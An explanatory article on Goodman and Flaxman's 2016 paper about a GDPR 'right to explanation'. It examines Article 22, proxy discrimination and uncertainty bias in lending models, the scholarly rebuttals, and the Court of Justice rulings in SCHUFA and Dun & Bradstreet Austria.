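# Seth Flaxman and the GDPR "right to explanation" for algorithmic decisions

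## Seth Flaxman, the 2016 paper and the law it discussed

Seth Flaxman is a computer scientist and statistician at the University of Oxford. Outside his field he is known for a short 2016 paper on European data protection law, written with Bryce Goodman, then a master's student at the Oxford Internet Institute. *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* discussed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union had adopted that April. Goodman and Flaxman argued that the GDPR would restrict many machine-learning systems (programs that learn from past data to make predictions about new cases) and would in effect create a "right to explanation", a right to learn why an algorithm reached a decision about oneself. Legal scholars began to dispute the claim about a right to explanation within months, and the EU's highest court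 ruled on the question in 2025.

Flaxman works mainly in Bayesian spatiotemporal statistics, and law is a sideline. He builds models of how something, often a disease, varies from place to place and over time, with a probability attached to each estimate. He studied computer science and mathematics at Harvard, spent a year in Geneva in the World Health Organization's unit on mortality and the burden of disease, and completed a PhD in machine learning and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in 2015. According to the University of Oxford's staff page *Seth Flaxman*, he was a postdoctoral researcher in Oxford's statistics department from 2015 to 2017, when he worked on the GDPR paper. He then moved to Imperial College London and is now an associate professor of computer science at Oxford. During the pandemic he belonged to the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team and, according to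 the Oxford Martin School's profile *Seth Flaxman*, led several of its publications, on public health measures against the virus and on children orphaned by it. Oxford lists the regulation of algorithms among the areas he has worked on, and the paper with Goodman remains his main public statement on the subject.

Goodman came to the subject from philosophy and business. The Oxford Internet Institute's page *Bryce Goodman* describes him as an entrepreneur with several start-up awards who took a master's degree there in 2015–16 and stayed on as a research associate until 2019. His thesis, *Big Data's Crooked Timbers*, was about algorithmic discrimination under the GDPR, and the later version of the joint paper cites it. According to Goodman's University of Oxford biography, the philosopher Luciano Floridi supervised the thesis. Soon afterwards, Floridi co-wrote the best-known rebuttal of the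 joint paper. Goodman later became chief strategist for artificial intelligence at the US Department of Defense's Innovation Unit. Neither Goodman nor Flaxman has a law degree, and they wrote for computer scientists.

### The paper

Goodman and Flaxman posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in June 2016. They presented it that summer in New York, at a workshop on human interpretability in machine learning held alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Some later writing on the law, such as *Do Algorithms Rule the World?* (2018), cites the workshop version. A revised preprint followed in August. *AI Magazine*, a journal of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, accepted the paper after peer review in July 2017 and published the eight-page journal version that October. By then Goodman and Flaxman had softened their claim about explanation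 and added a list of remedies for people whose rights a company infringes.

In the paper's introduction, Goodman and Flaxman wrote that the GDPR was "potentially prohibiting a wide swath of algorithms" then in use for recommendations, credit and insurance, advertising and social networks, and that it could force a complete overhaul of standard techniques. They then discussed two difficulties. They thought the law's provisions on discrimination were either too weak to matter or too strict to obey, depending on how one read them. Explanation was also difficult because many of the most accurate models are the hardest for a person to understand.

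Goodman and Flaxman nevertheless welcomed the law. They called the problems it raised for machine learning "good problems to have", because these would push researchers towards algorithms that were fair and open to inspection as well as efficient. They pointed out that irrelevant factors often sway human decisions, citing studies of judges among their evidence. A person's prejudice is hard to find and harder to remove, but with some kinds of algorithm, an analyst can measure the bias and then correct it. They therefore argued that algorithms, "properly applied", could be more accurate, fairer and more transparent than human decision-makers.

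That last step is a statement of belief, and it depends heavily on the phrase "properly applied." Goodman and Flaxman did not test an algorithm against human decision-makers, and they allowed that the methods for correcting bias worked only for certain types of profiling and might never be widely adopted. Still, the belief explains the tone of the paper. Goodman and Flaxman expected the GDPR to be difficult for industry and good for computer science, though the paper is easy to mistake for a complaint about regulation or a campaign against algorithms.

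### Why a new law on an old subject mattered

The Data Protection Directive of 1995, which the GDPR replaced, already had a rule on automated decisions. Goodman and Flaxman conceded that on the surface the new law merely repeated the old one, but they gave three reasons for thinking the change was large.

The first was the type of law. A directive sets goals that each member state writes its own statute to meet, so the 1995 rules differed from country to country. A regulation applies directly, without a national statute. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) has applied since 25 May 2018 (the paper gave April). The paper's statement that it "simply is the law for member states" is right as a general rule, but a person's protection can still depend on the country because the GDPR leaves national parliaments some room. Article 23 lets them restrict the rights discussed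 below for purposes such as national security, crime prevention or taxation, provided the restriction is necessary and proportionate. Article 22 also allows national law to authorise automated decisions.

The second reason was the size of the possible fines. The directive had set no maximum and left the amounts to each country. Under Article 83 of the GDPR, a company that infringes people's rights over automated decisions faces a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 4% limit is the higher one once turnover passes 500 million euros. For a company with a turnover of 100 billion euros, the maximum is 4 billion, which is why Goodman and Flaxman warned that Google and Facebook could face fines in the billions. A regulator setting an actual fine must weigh factors including the gravity of the infringement, whether the company acted deliberately,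 and what it did to limit the harm.

The third reason was geographical reach, which Goodman and Flaxman overstated. They called the law's scope "explicitly global" and wrote that it bound any company processing the personal data of EU residents. Article 3 is narrower. It covers organisations with an establishment in the EU, wherever they do the processing. It covers organisations without one only if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor people's behaviour there, whether or not those people are residents. A New York hotel that caters to local trade does not fall under the GDPR just because a Parisian takes a room. But the law does protect an American tourist in Rome against a foreign firm that tracks her movements around the city. Goodman and Flaxman's practical point still holds, since the large American technology companies plainly do offer services to people in the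 EU.

The 2017 version by Goodman and Flaxman added the means of enforcement to these three points. A person can complain to a national data protection authority, sue the company, claim compensation for damage, and ask a non-profit organisation to act for her. Goodman and Flaxman thought that such rights would make the law's protection usable in practice.

### Article 22 and a refused loan

Much of the later argument depends on the difference between the GDPR's articles and its recitals. The 99 articles are legally binding. The 173 recitals, the numbered paragraphs of the preamble, give the reasons for the articles and help courts interpret them, but create no duties of their own. The articles use "shall" when setting out a person's rights, while the recitals use "should".

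Article 22 is the article on automated decisions. Suppose that a woman applies to a bank online for a loan. Software scores her answers along with her credit record and turns her down within seconds, and no employee looks at the case. In the language of the GDPR she is the data subject, the person whom the personal data are about. The bank is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process them. (Goodman and Flaxman often wrote "data processor" where they meant the controller. A processor, in the GDPR, is a contractor that handles data on a controller's behalf.)

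Paragraph 1 of Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. If a loan officer studies the score and makes up her own mind, the decision is not solely automated. If software chooses which advertisement to show, the effect will usually be too slight. An automatic loan refusal meets both conditions, and Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, along with online recruitment without human involvement. The paragraph covers credit scoring but probably not most recommendation systems, which is one reason to doubt the claim in the paper's introduction about a "wide swath" of algorithms.

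The paragraph also leaves open whether this is a right that the applicant has to invoke by objecting, or a ban that binds the bank whether she objects or not. Goodman and Flaxman read it as a ban. So does Ireland's Data Protection Commission, whose guidance *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* permits such processing only where one of the exceptions applies.

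Those exceptions are in paragraph 2, and there are three. The bank may decide by software alone if

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the applicant;
- EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards; or
- she has given her explicit consent.

A bank would most likely rely on the exception for contracts or the one for explicit consent. The contract exception requires the automated decision to be "necessary", which is open to dispute because banks lent money for a long time without software. Consent is simpler, at least for a lender that asks for it clearly and gives the applicant a real choice. Together, the exceptions cover a lot of ordinary commerce, so many companies mainly need to know what they owe people once an exception applies.

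When the decision is based on contract or consent, paragraph 3 requires the bank to take suitable measures to protect the applicant. She must at least be able to have a human being at the bank step in, put her side of the case, and contest the refusal. Paragraph 3 does not list an explanation among these measures. If a statute authorises the decision, paragraph 3 does not apply, and her safeguards are those the statute provides.

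Even under an exception, paragraph 4 bars the bank from basing its decision on the special categories of data listed in Article 9, such as ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation. The bank may use such data only if the applicant has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest, and in either case it must have suitable safeguards in place. The paragraph plainly stops the bank from using her medical history in the score without her consent. The paper's argument on discrimination centres on whether it also stops the bank from using her postcode, which may be a fair guide to her ethnicity.

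### What the bank has to disclose

The duties to inform come earlier in the GDPR, in Articles 13 to 15. All three use the same formula. The controller must disclose that it makes decisions of the Article 22 kind and must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance of the processing and its likely consequences for the person. They differ in the occasion:

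| Provision | When it applies | In the case of the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | When the controller collects data from the person herself | The applicant fills in the bank's form |
| Article 14 | When the controller gets the data elsewhere; normally within a month at the latest | The bank obtains her record from a credit agency |
| Article 15 | When the person asks | She writes to the bank after the refusal |

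Article 12 requires the information to be concise, intelligible and in plain language, so a printout of the model's source code would not be enough. The bank must normally answer a request within a month, free of charge. But no article defines "meaningful" or "logic". A bank could read the phrase as requiring a general description of how it scores applicants, or the reasons why it refused this applicant. Goodman and Flaxman based their right to explanation chiefly on these words, and immediately asked what would be technically necessary to satisfy them.

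Recital 71 repeats the safeguards of Article 22(3) and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". This is the only place where the GDPR explicitly mentions a right to have a particular decision explained, and the recital is not binding. Oddly, the 2016 text of the paper never quotes the phrase.

Goodman and Flaxman drew only on the second half of Recital 71, which concerns the quality of the algorithm itself. Under it, controllers should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, keep the risk of error low, and prevent discriminatory effects on people on grounds such as ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation. They noted that a recital "is not itself law", but wrote in the same sentence that this one "explicitly requires" controllers to act, which is too strong. The nearest binding rule in Article 22 is paragraph 4, which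 concerns the data that go into a decision, whereas the recital concerns effects, which can be discriminatory even when the decision uses no sensitive data.

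## Discrimination, proxies and uncertain predictions

Goodman and Flaxman treated Article 22(4) and Recital 71 as a single mandate against discrimination, and asked what it would require of someone building a model. The answer depended on how broadly one reads "special categories of personal data". They concluded that the requirement was "ineffective" under a narrow interpretation and "infeasible" under a broad one.

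### Two readings of sensitive data

Under what they called the minimal interpretation, the restriction covers only variables that directly record sensitive information, such as a field for ethnic origin in a bank's database. The bank can comply by deleting the field, but this achieves little if other variables act as proxies and carry much of the same information. In the paper's example, a lender uses geographic data, and one region has many minority or low-income residents. The lender's decisions will then partly follow race and income, even though neither was an input to the model.

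The effect can be strong. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for loans, half from the north of a city and half from the south, and that 400 of the northerners and 50 of the southerners belong to an ethnic minority. A lender that turns down everyone from the north refuses 400 of the 450 minority applicants (89%) and 100 of the other 550 (18%).

The maximal interpretation counts every variable correlated with a sensitive one as sensitive too, so the lender would have to remove the postcode as well. Goodman and Flaxman objected that this could leave a "virtually useless" predictor. They cited the computer scientists Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer, who had pointed out that a postcode can reveal race and still hold "useful, non-discriminatory information on loan defaulting". Goodman and Flaxman also doubted that anyone could find all the correlations in a large dataset. A link between an IP address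 and race is much less obvious than the link between an address and income. Consultants from Deloitte had told a conference of actuaries that shopping histories and other outside data could predict a life insurance applicant's health about as accurately as a medical examination.

The paper wrongly lists "finances" among the sensitive categories "referred to in Article 9". The error appears in both the 2016 preprint and the journal version, and it affects the loan example. A bank may openly score applicants on income, so the postcode problem falls under Article 22(4) only where postcode stands in for race, not income. Article 9 also omits sex and age, so neither interpretation would stop a model from using them.

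The case against the maximal interpretation is also overstated. Under the exception for explicit consent, a bank could ask applicants for permission to use a postcode that counted as sensitive, though it would need another way to assess those who declined. This would be burdensome but possible for one or two variables, while "infeasible" is a fair description of doing it for thousands.

### Inferred data in the Court of Justice

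Six years later, in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022, case C-184/20), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide how far Article 9 reaches. The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that obliged heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission put most of each declaration online, including the name of the official's spouse or partner. A name is not sensitive in itself, but anyone who reads that a man's partner is another man can infer his sexual orientation.

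The Court of Justice has held that Article 9 covers data that disclose a person's sexual orientation only indirectly. The article's wording gave some support to a narrower view, since it covers data "revealing" ethnic origin or political opinions but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" suggests a more direct link. The Court rejected this distinction because the GDPR itself defines health data as data that "reveal" a person's state of health, and because a narrow reading would undermine the stronger protection Article 9 is meant to give.

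This makes the minimal interpretation very hard to defend, since Article 22(4) takes its categories from Article 9. But the Court did not necessarily adopt the maximal one. The case concerned publication, not scoring, and a partner's name makes the inference about a particular person almost certain, whereas a postcode only changes its probability. The Court went further in its 2024 *Lindenapotheke* ruling, which held that online orders for medicines are health data even if it is only probable that the customer will take the medicine. Neither judgment specifies how probable an inference must be. Under that approach, a district where nine in ten residents belong to one minority might qualify, and a mixed one might not. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional lawyers, called the provision difficult to handle in practice because, with AI, almost any data can become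 relevant.

In 2025 the European Commission came close to restoring the minimal interpretation. A draft of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, leaked that November. According to *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the draft protected only data that "directly revealed" a sensitive trait. The business news site PYMNTS quoted a clause excluding anything learned through an "intellectual operation involving comparison, cross-referencing, collation or deduction", which is close to the Court's description of what Article 9 covers. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research body, gave the example of a courier company that tracks its employees' phones, notices one employee's regular visits to a clinic and infers an illness. Under the draft, that inference would have lost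 its special protection, and the company could have kept it for decisions about promotion.

The Commission dropped the change before it published the proposal on 19 November. The rest of the data package is still under negotiation, and for now the Court's broad reading is the law. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that the member states agreed their position in October 2026, that the European Parliament is likely to settle its own in February 2027, and that any line can change until the two reach a deal.

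### Judging outcomes

Both interpretations in the paper treat the law as controlling what goes into a model, but Recital 71 is about discriminatory effects. If the law is read as targeting those effects, a lender could keep the postcode, count its refusals by ethnic group, and account for any gap. In the invented city, it would find refusal rates of 89% and 18%. It would then check whether northerners repay less often than southerners with the same income and credit record. If they do, the lender can at least argue that using the postcode is justified, but if they don't, it should drop the postcode because it adds nothing.

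EU equality law already follows this pattern. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Goodman and Flaxman leave this law out of their dilemma. Goodman moved closer to its approach in a follow-up article, *Discrimination, Data Sanitisation and Auditing* (2016), which discussed auditing algorithms as a way to address gaps in the GDPR.

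So the dilemma does not cover every option, though the middle reading has its own weaknesses. Its only basis in the GDPR is a recital. Someone also has to choose which outcomes to compare, and researchers' proposed measures of fairness often contradict one another. The most awkward difficulty is that a bank cannot count refusals by ethnic group unless it knows applicants' ethnicity, and Article 9 severely restricts its right to hold that information.

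The EU has since dealt with much of this last problem. Article 10(5) of its 2024 AI Act let "providers", the companies that develop AI systems, process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring. "Deployers", such as a bank that bought its scoring software from another company, had no such permission.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a in July 2026. Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems, may now also use sensitive data for the same purpose. Any company that does so must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not work, restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for limits of this kind in January, according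 to the National Law Review.

For deployers, and for systems outside the high-risk class, Article 4a only gives permission and expressly creates no duty to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems do have such a duty, but the same regulation postponed the obligations for credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027 (Rijo 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). A bank can now lawfully run the outcome test, but the AI Act does not yet require it to.

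### Uncertainty bias

Goodman and Flaxman also described a problem they called uncertainty bias, which they thought removing variables would not address. It arises when a group is under-represented in the data, which makes predictions about its members less certain, and the algorithm is risk-averse, so it favours predictions made with more confidence. A lender can then turn away a whole group that repays as reliably as everyone else.

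They illustrated this by repeatedly simulating samples of 500 people, varying the share who were non-white. Everyone had a 95% chance of repaying a loan, regardless of race. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, and applied a cautious rule that offered a loan only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for an applicant's chance of repayment was above 90%. This interval is a margin of error around the estimate, and it narrows as data accumulate. White applicants always received loans, but non-white applicants received none when they made up less than 30% of the population.

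The paper does not say where the 30% comes from. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, comes out very close to it. Logistic regression works on the scale of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of repayment divided by the chance of default. A 95% chance is 2.944 on this scale, and the 90% threshold is 2.197. If race is the only predictor, the estimate for non-white applicants depends only on the *n* non-white people in the sample, and its standard error is 1/√(0.95 × 0.05 × *n*), or 1/√(0.0475*n*). The lower end of the interval lies 1.96 standard errors below the estimate, so the lender makes an offer if

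2.944 − 1.96/√(0.0475*n*) > 2.197

This holds once *n* reaches about 145, which is 29% of 500. The figure assumes that exactly 95% of the group repaid, and chance will move the threshold up or down in any one sample.

The inequality depends on the number of people in the group, not on its share of the population. In a sample of 5,000, the same 145 people would be 2.9%. The 30% threshold is therefore a product of the small sample, and a bank with millions of records would not refuse a large ethnic minority for this reason. The groups at risk are those that stay small in absolute terms, such as recent arrivals from a single country. Goodman and Flaxman mentioned in a footnote that public health researchers sometimes oversample minorities, which helps because it raises the count.

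Their claim about removing variables fails in their own example, where race is the only predictor they describe. If the lender drops race, all 500 people share one estimate. The lower end of its interval is about 92.7%, so everyone gets a loan. Even the minimal interpretation would normally require the lender to drop race.

The claim holds only if the model uses other features that are rare in the data and more common in the small group. Goodman and Flaxman hinted at this when they noted that real classifiers combine occupation, location and spending, and that rare combinations have few observations. Suppose a lender deletes ethnicity but keeps the country where an applicant took her degree, and only 40 past borrowers studied in that country. If the model estimates the repayment rate of those 40 separately, the lower end of the interval falls to about 82%, even if they repay at the usual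 rate. The lender refuses her and everyone else who studied there, and most of them may belong to one minority.

Deleting the country of study would help, as would deleting everything else linked to ethnicity. The width of the interval depends on the inputs, so if the remaining inputs together held no information about ethnicity, the intervals would be no wider for one ethnic group than for another. Deleting every linked input would therefore eliminate uncertainty bias, but it would leave the useless predictor that Goodman and Flaxman warned of. They were right about the partial deletions that a real lender could manage.

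### Learning only from the loans one makes

More data would reduce the uncertainty, but a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Goodman and Flaxman noted briefly that a small initial bias would grow as an algorithm gathered more examples from the groups it already favoured. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about this feedback. A bank that assumes every applicant it refuses would probably have defaulted never discovers its mistakes, and the assumption most harms people whom banks have excluded in the past.

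Lee and colleagues proposed reversing the cautious rule, so that a bank would be more likely to grant a loan when its prediction is uncertain, because the loan also provides information. They distinguished this from affirmative action because the extra loans depend on uncertainty, not group membership. In their simulations, even a simple policy of this kind improved measures of fairness without lowering the lender's returns. The data were artificial, so the result is little guide to how much a real bank would gain or lose. In Goodman and Flaxman's setting, a bank with 50 non-white borrowers would need 95 more to reach the threshold, and about five of them would default. If the true repayment rate were 85% instead of 95%, about 14 would default, and the bank cannot know in advance which rate is correct.

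Exploration also carries a legal risk. Because it involves chance, two applicants with the same data can receive different answers, and Lee and colleagues warn that this could breach European non-discrimination law. However, Article 4a of the AI Act singles out systems whose outputs influence their later inputs as a reason to allow checks with sensitive data, and a lending system that learns from its own loans fits that description.

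Other recent work treats uncertainty as a question of fairness. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (2025) proposes a fairness measure for language models that accounts for how certain a model is about each group. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) argues that equal reliability may not be enough. Some methods give a human decision-maker a list of possible answers, and their designers can make the list contain the right answer equally often for every group. But the lists may still be longer for some groups. People decide more accurately with short lists, so the groups with longer lists benefit less.

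Uncertainty also limits the outcome test. *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026) points out that most research on fairness yields single estimates with no margin of error. For a small group, that margin is large. If a bank refuses 10 of 50 applicants from one minority and 15% of everyone else, the minority's refusal rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 31%. An auditor could not tell from these figures whether the minority fares worse, better or the same.

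## Does the GDPR give a right to an explanation?

Goodman and Flaxman ended their discussion of discrimination by saying that remedying it requires understanding how it arises, which requires explanations a human can follow. They then argued that the GDPR entitles people to such explanations.

Goodman and Flaxman made their legal argument in one paragraph of their paper. They began with the safeguards that Article 22 requires when a company makes automated decisions, and wrote that the article does not elaborate on these beyond "the right to obtain human intervention". They then cited Articles 13 and 14, which entitle a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and asked what it would take "to explain an algorithm's decision".

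Article 22(3) does list other safeguards, including the right to contest the decision, and the journal version quotes them a few pages earlier. A more serious weakness is that Goodman and Flaxman moved, without comment, from "the logic involved", which may mean only how a system works in general, to "an algorithm's decision", which is a single result. Much of the later dispute was about that step.

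### Three versions of the claim

Both the wording of the claim and its legal basis changed between 2016 and 2017.

| Version | The law and the "right to explanation" | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop paper, summer 2016 | "will also create" | A recital |
| Revised preprint, August 2016 | "will also effectively create" | Articles 13 and 14 |
| *AI Magazine*, October 2017 | "may also effectively create" | Articles 13 and 14 |

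The workshop paper, Goodman and Flaxman's *EU regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016), quoted the wrong law. It presented an "Article 11" as an excerpt from the GDPR, but the text comes from the directive on data processing by police and criminal justice authorities, which the EU adopted alongside the GDPR. The article opens with "Member States shall provide", which is how directives are worded. The recital quoted in the paper, which mentions "an explanation of the decision reached", is also from that directive. Recital 71 of the GDPR contains almost the same phrase, so the mistake did little harm to the claim about explanation. The August revision used the right law and dropped the phrase.

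The journal version is more cautious in other ways. The workshop paper's claim that the law "will" pose large challenges for industry became "may", and the right it describes now covers only decisions that significantly affect a person, not any decision about them. The main text does not explain these changes. The rebuttal described below was already in print, but the manuscript in Oxford's repository does not list it as a reference, so there is no good evidence that criticism prompted the changes.

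### The case against the right

The best-known rebuttal came in 2017 from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi at the Oxford Internet Institute. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* argued that the GDPR as adopted did not contain the right that others had announced. The three did not oppose such a right. They feared that the GDPR would prove "toothless" and proposed ways to strengthen it.

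They began by distinguishing two meanings of "explanation". A bank can explain how its system works: what data it uses, how it sorts applicants, and what a low score leads to. Or it can explain why the system refused a particular applicant, including the weight it gave to each of her details. Before the decision, the bank can explain only how the system works, but afterwards it can explain both. They allowed that if a bank disclosed the whole of a simple model, an applicant could work out her result in advance. They said people were claiming a right to an explanation of a particular decision after it was made, and they looked for that right in three parts of the GDPR.

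Article 22(3) does not mention an explanation. Recital 71 does, but it is not binding. Wachter and colleagues cited an older judgment of the Court of Justice, which held that a recital may "cast light on the interpretation" of a rule but cannot itself be a rule. They added that regulators could not fairly fine companies for breaching a duty that no article explicitly stated.

They also thought the omission was deliberate. In 2013 the European Parliament's draft put a right to "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" in the article itself. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, preferred to put it in a recital, and the final text did so. This is good evidence that the negotiators decided against a binding right in Article 22, but weaker evidence about the other articles.

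The draft also makes the phrase's meaning less certain. Parliament attached it to a right to "human assessment", so the explanation would apparently cover the decision a person reached after reviewing the case. In their workshop paper, Goodman and Flaxman had inserted the word "algorithmic" before "assessment".

Wachter and colleagues argued that Articles 13 and 14 do not give a right to an explanation of a decision, because a bank, for example, usually has to provide the information before it has decided anything. These articles also refer to paragraphs 1 and 4 of Article 22, not to paragraph 3, which requires the safeguards. This undermines Goodman and Flaxman's reading of "meaningful information" as one of those safeguards.

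Article 15 was harder to dismiss, because an applicant can invoke it after a refusal. Goodman and Flaxman had barely mentioned it. Wachter and colleagues accepted that it might seem to support the right, but argued that it refers to future effects. It covers the "envisaged consequences" of the processing, which is an odd way to describe the effects of a decision that a company has already made. It also repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, which they had interpreted as covering only the system in general.

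They found support in national law under the 1995 directive. Germany gave people a right to know the "logical structure" of automated processing and a separate right to the main reasons for a decision against them. If "logic" already covered reasons, the German parliament would not have needed both. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice also allowed the credit agency SCHUFA to keep its scoring formula secret, including the weights, although the court did not think the case involved automated decision-making. Austrian practice was less consistent. Austria's data protection commission had once indicated that a person could learn the criteria and their weights, subject to trade secret protection.

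Wachter and colleagues concluded that the GDPR gave people only a limited "right to be informed" about how a system works. They thought this could change if a national parliament legislated or companies volunteered explanations. Courts might also read a right to explanation into Article 22(3), on the ground that nobody can contest a decision without understanding it, or derive one from Article 15, which Wachter and colleagues called "plausible (but unlikely)".

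### The argument from "meaningful information"

Two replies appeared in the same journal later that year. In *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, Selbst and Powles complained that neither Oxford paper had properly examined the most important phrase. They argued that Goodman and Flaxman had asserted a right without working it out, and that Wachter and colleagues had disproved only a narrow version, since a right to learn how a system works is already a right to some kind of explanation. They worried that the rebuttal's title claimed more than its argument showed, and predicted that the first company taken to court would cite the paper anyway.

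They proposed a practical test, under which information is "meaningful" if the person who receives it, who probably has no technical training, can use it. At a minimum, it must let her exercise her rights under the GDPR, such as the right to contest the decision, and tell whether she has a claim for discrimination. They pointed out that the GDPR had added "meaningful" to the old directive's "knowledge of the logic involved", and that the equivalents of "meaningful" in other languages include words for "useful".

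They also argued that how a system works cannot be separated from why it decided a case. Most trained models are deterministic, so the same data always produce the same result. Suppose a bank gives 40 points for a steady job, 30 for a clean payment record and 20 for five years at one address, and lends to anyone with at least 60. An applicant with a steady job, some missed payments and a new flat has 40 points. If she knows the rules, she can work out why the bank refused her, and that either a clean record or five years at one address would have been enough.

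But this works only because the rules are short and she has all of them. A company might instead give her a list of the factors it considers, which would not tell her which ones counted against her. A complete account of the model would settle every case, but this gives Selbst and Powles's argument little support because they accepted that the GDPR does not require one. Their argument about purpose is stronger. A description too general to help an applicant challenge her refusal is not meaningful to her, even if it is accurate.

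The data protection authorities were not yet persuaded. In their draft guidelines of October 2017, they interpreted Article 15 as implying general oversight "rather than a right to an explanation of a particular decision", as Selbst and Powles acknowledged.

Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé gave the other reply in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* (2017). They argued that Articles 13 to 15, read together with Article 22, give people a right to "legibility", meaning that they must be able to understand the information as well as obtain it. In their view, this right covers both an algorithm's design and how a company uses it. They also argued that Article 22 should still apply when a human has only a nominal role in the decision, and that trade secrets should limit the right only modestly.

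### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice eventually took up the question in a dispute over a phone contract in Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency pleaded trade secrecy and lost in court in 2019, but told her nothing more. It had already sent her a score that indicated very good credit, and had said only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the 2019 decision, considered this information sufficient. CK went back to court, and the Vienna judges asked the Court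 of Justice what the GDPR required.

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives a person "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of the result it produced.

The Court relied mainly on the purpose of the right to information. When a company makes a solely automated decision about a person, the main reason for informing her is to let her express her point of view and contest the decision, as Article 22(3) allows. Those rights cannot fully protect her if she does not understand the reasons for the decision. The Court then cited Recital 71 as confirmation that she must be able to obtain an explanation. This fits the recital's limited status, since the Court used it to interpret a binding article, not as a rule in itself. The Court also compared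 translations of "meaningful", as Selbst and Powles had done. The Dutch word suggests usefulness, the Romanian relevance and the Polish importance, and the Court treated these meanings as complementary.

An explanation must describe the procedure and principles the company "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. For a credit profile like CK's, the Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Chris Russell, had proposed this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, in 2017. Their article, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, still denied that a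 binding right existed.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the agency to give CK much more, including the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the agency's account. The Court of Justice did not require all this, but it held that if the agency had sent CK a good score and the phone company a bad one, the agency had to explain the difference.

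The Court of Justice of the European Union gave companies less room to withhold information as trade secrets than Wachter and colleagues had expected. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. In many cases, access and secrecy may not conflict, because a company can tell an applicant what would have changed her result without revealing its formula.

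The judgment supports Goodman and Flaxman's conclusion more than their argument. They identified the right phrase but relied on Articles 13 and 14, where the objection about timing still applies because a notice that a bank sends before a decision cannot contain the reasons for it. Wachter and colleagues were right that Article 15 was a better basis, that a recital cannot create a right on its own, and that the GDPR does not generally require a company to disclose its algorithm.

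They wrongly concluded that Article 15 covers only the general workings of a system. The Court adopted the interpretation they had called unlikely, because a right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who cannot understand it. They had anticipated this reason but connected it with Article 22(3), not Article 15. Selbst and Powles came closest to the result, since the Court's approach is very similar to their practical test.

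Who can get an explanation also depends on which article the right is based on. The safeguards in Article 22(3) apply only when a decision rests on a contract or consent. Article 15(1)(h) has no such restriction, so a person can also ask for an explanation when a statute authorises the automated decision, unless national law validly limits the right of access.

### Which decisions count

The right still applies only to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Wachter and colleagues had warned that a company might avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. In their 2017 draft guidelines, the authorities rejected this workaround, requiring human oversight to be more than "a token gesture" and to be carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

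Credit scoring posed a different problem, because the agency that calculates a score is usually not the company that acts on it. SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. On that view, SCHUFA had no duty to explain a score, even though it could, and the bank that might have that duty didn't know how the score was calculated.

The Court of Justice closed this gap in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It also read Article 22 as a ban, as Goodman and Flaxman had. The ruling mattered for CK because her claim was against an agency that had never itself refused her anything. The Court had suspended her case until it decided *SCHUFA*.

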